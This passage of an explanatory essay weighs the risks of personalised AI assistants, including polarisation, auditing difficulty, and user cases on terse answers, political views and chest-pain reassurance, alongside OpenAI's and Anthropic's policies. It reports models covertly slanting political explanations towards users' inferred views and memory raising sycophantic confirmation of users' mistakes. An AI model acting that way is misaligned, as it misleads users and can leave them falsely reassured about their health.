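The fifth premise is easy to defend for tone but hard for news. If every user gets political explanations that suit their existing views, people may come to have too little information in common to argue productively. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists such polarisation as a risk to society, along with unequal access, because people who are good with technology may get most of the benefit.

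Pooled training can narrow public debate too, by making everyone's views more alike. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. By contrast, Jain and colleagues cite research in which people searched for information more selectively when they used language models to learn about politics. Neither result shows whether a personalised model would narrow opinion more than a pooled one.

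Personalisation also makes accountability harder, because regulators can test one model more easily than a million versions of it. Gârbacea replies that developers can adapt style and emphasis while holding accuracy and safety constant for everyone. Testing is then possible but not simple, because auditors would have to check many user profiles to confirm that accuracy and safety do not vary. The advice study found differences that a test without user history would have missed.

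### Three users

A user's preference for terse answers is easy to state and follow, and it affects hardly anyone else. Gârbacea counts length and tone among the things that are clearly appropriate to personalise. OpenAI's revised Spec likewise drops most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to the user, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The one reservation is that a short answer can omit something important. If the user asks how much paracetamol they can take, the answer should include the daily maximum, even if that takes another sentence.

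A second user wants their political views confirmed. Under the revised Spec, a user may explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. A user who asks for the best case against a new tax knows that they are getting one side, but if they ask what the tax does and the model slants its answer towards their views without saying so, they may think the answer is neutral.

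The advice study's other experiment suggests that this slant can occur. Participants rated a model's political explanations as about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, when the model had correctly inferred their politics. Some of this shift could be useful, for example if the explanation addresses a concern the reader really has.

The third user has felt tightness in their chest while climbing stairs this week and wants to hear that it is nothing. Their profile records that they get anxious about their health and dislike alarming answers. That is a good reason to answer calmly and skip the list of rare diseases, but the answer should still say that chest tightness on exertion needs prompt medical attention. If the symptom were a twitching eyelid after a bad night's sleep, reassurance would usually be accurate, so the user's preference would not conflict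 with their interests.

In the science and medicine test, Mem0's notes raised GPT-5.2's sycophancy from 1.1% to 3.5%. For every 1,000 questions that the model could answer correctly and that a user had misunderstood, it would confirm about 24 more users' mistakes. That rate is worrying when users ask about symptoms such as chest pain, though it would be small for trivia.

### Who draws the line

Gârbacea's rule is that developers may personalise behaviour that mainly affects the user but must keep behaviour that affects others the same for everyone. The chest-pain case does not fit this rule well, because the person endangered by false reassurance is the user. Gârbacea still forbids such reassurance by requiring factual accuracy whatever the user prefers. That prohibition needs a different justification, perhaps that nobody can meaningfully choose to be misled by an answer they believe is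 true.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose three tiers of limits. The law sets restrictions that nobody can waive, the company adds its own, and users choose freely within both. This establishes whose rules take priority but not what the rules should be. Companies would presumably decide most of the cases above.

OpenAI tries to avoid both flattery and paternalism. The passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warn against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if models chose which instructions to follow according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be adjudicating morality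 at a very broad level.

In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) commits that personalisation in ChatGPT will not override any principle above the level of a guideline, the Spec's weakest kind of default. Mowshowitz reports that the section containing this commitment did not change in 2026. Explicit instructions also take precedence over preferences the model has inferred.

Anthropic's published memory policy restricts what Claude keeps, whereas OpenAI's new rules mostly concern how a model uses the information it has. By default, Claude's memory would hold nothing about the second user's politics or the third user's anxiety. That lowers the risk of a hidden slant, but a user who wants Claude to remember a drug allergy has to turn the setting on. OpenAI's approach keeps more of the benefit but relies on the model to judge, each time, whether a remembered fact is current, relevant and suitable for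 the audience.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. KIberblick suggests asking the model why it personalised an answer, and the Spec requires the model to explain this honestly. A more reliable check is to ask the same question with memory switched off and compare the two answers.
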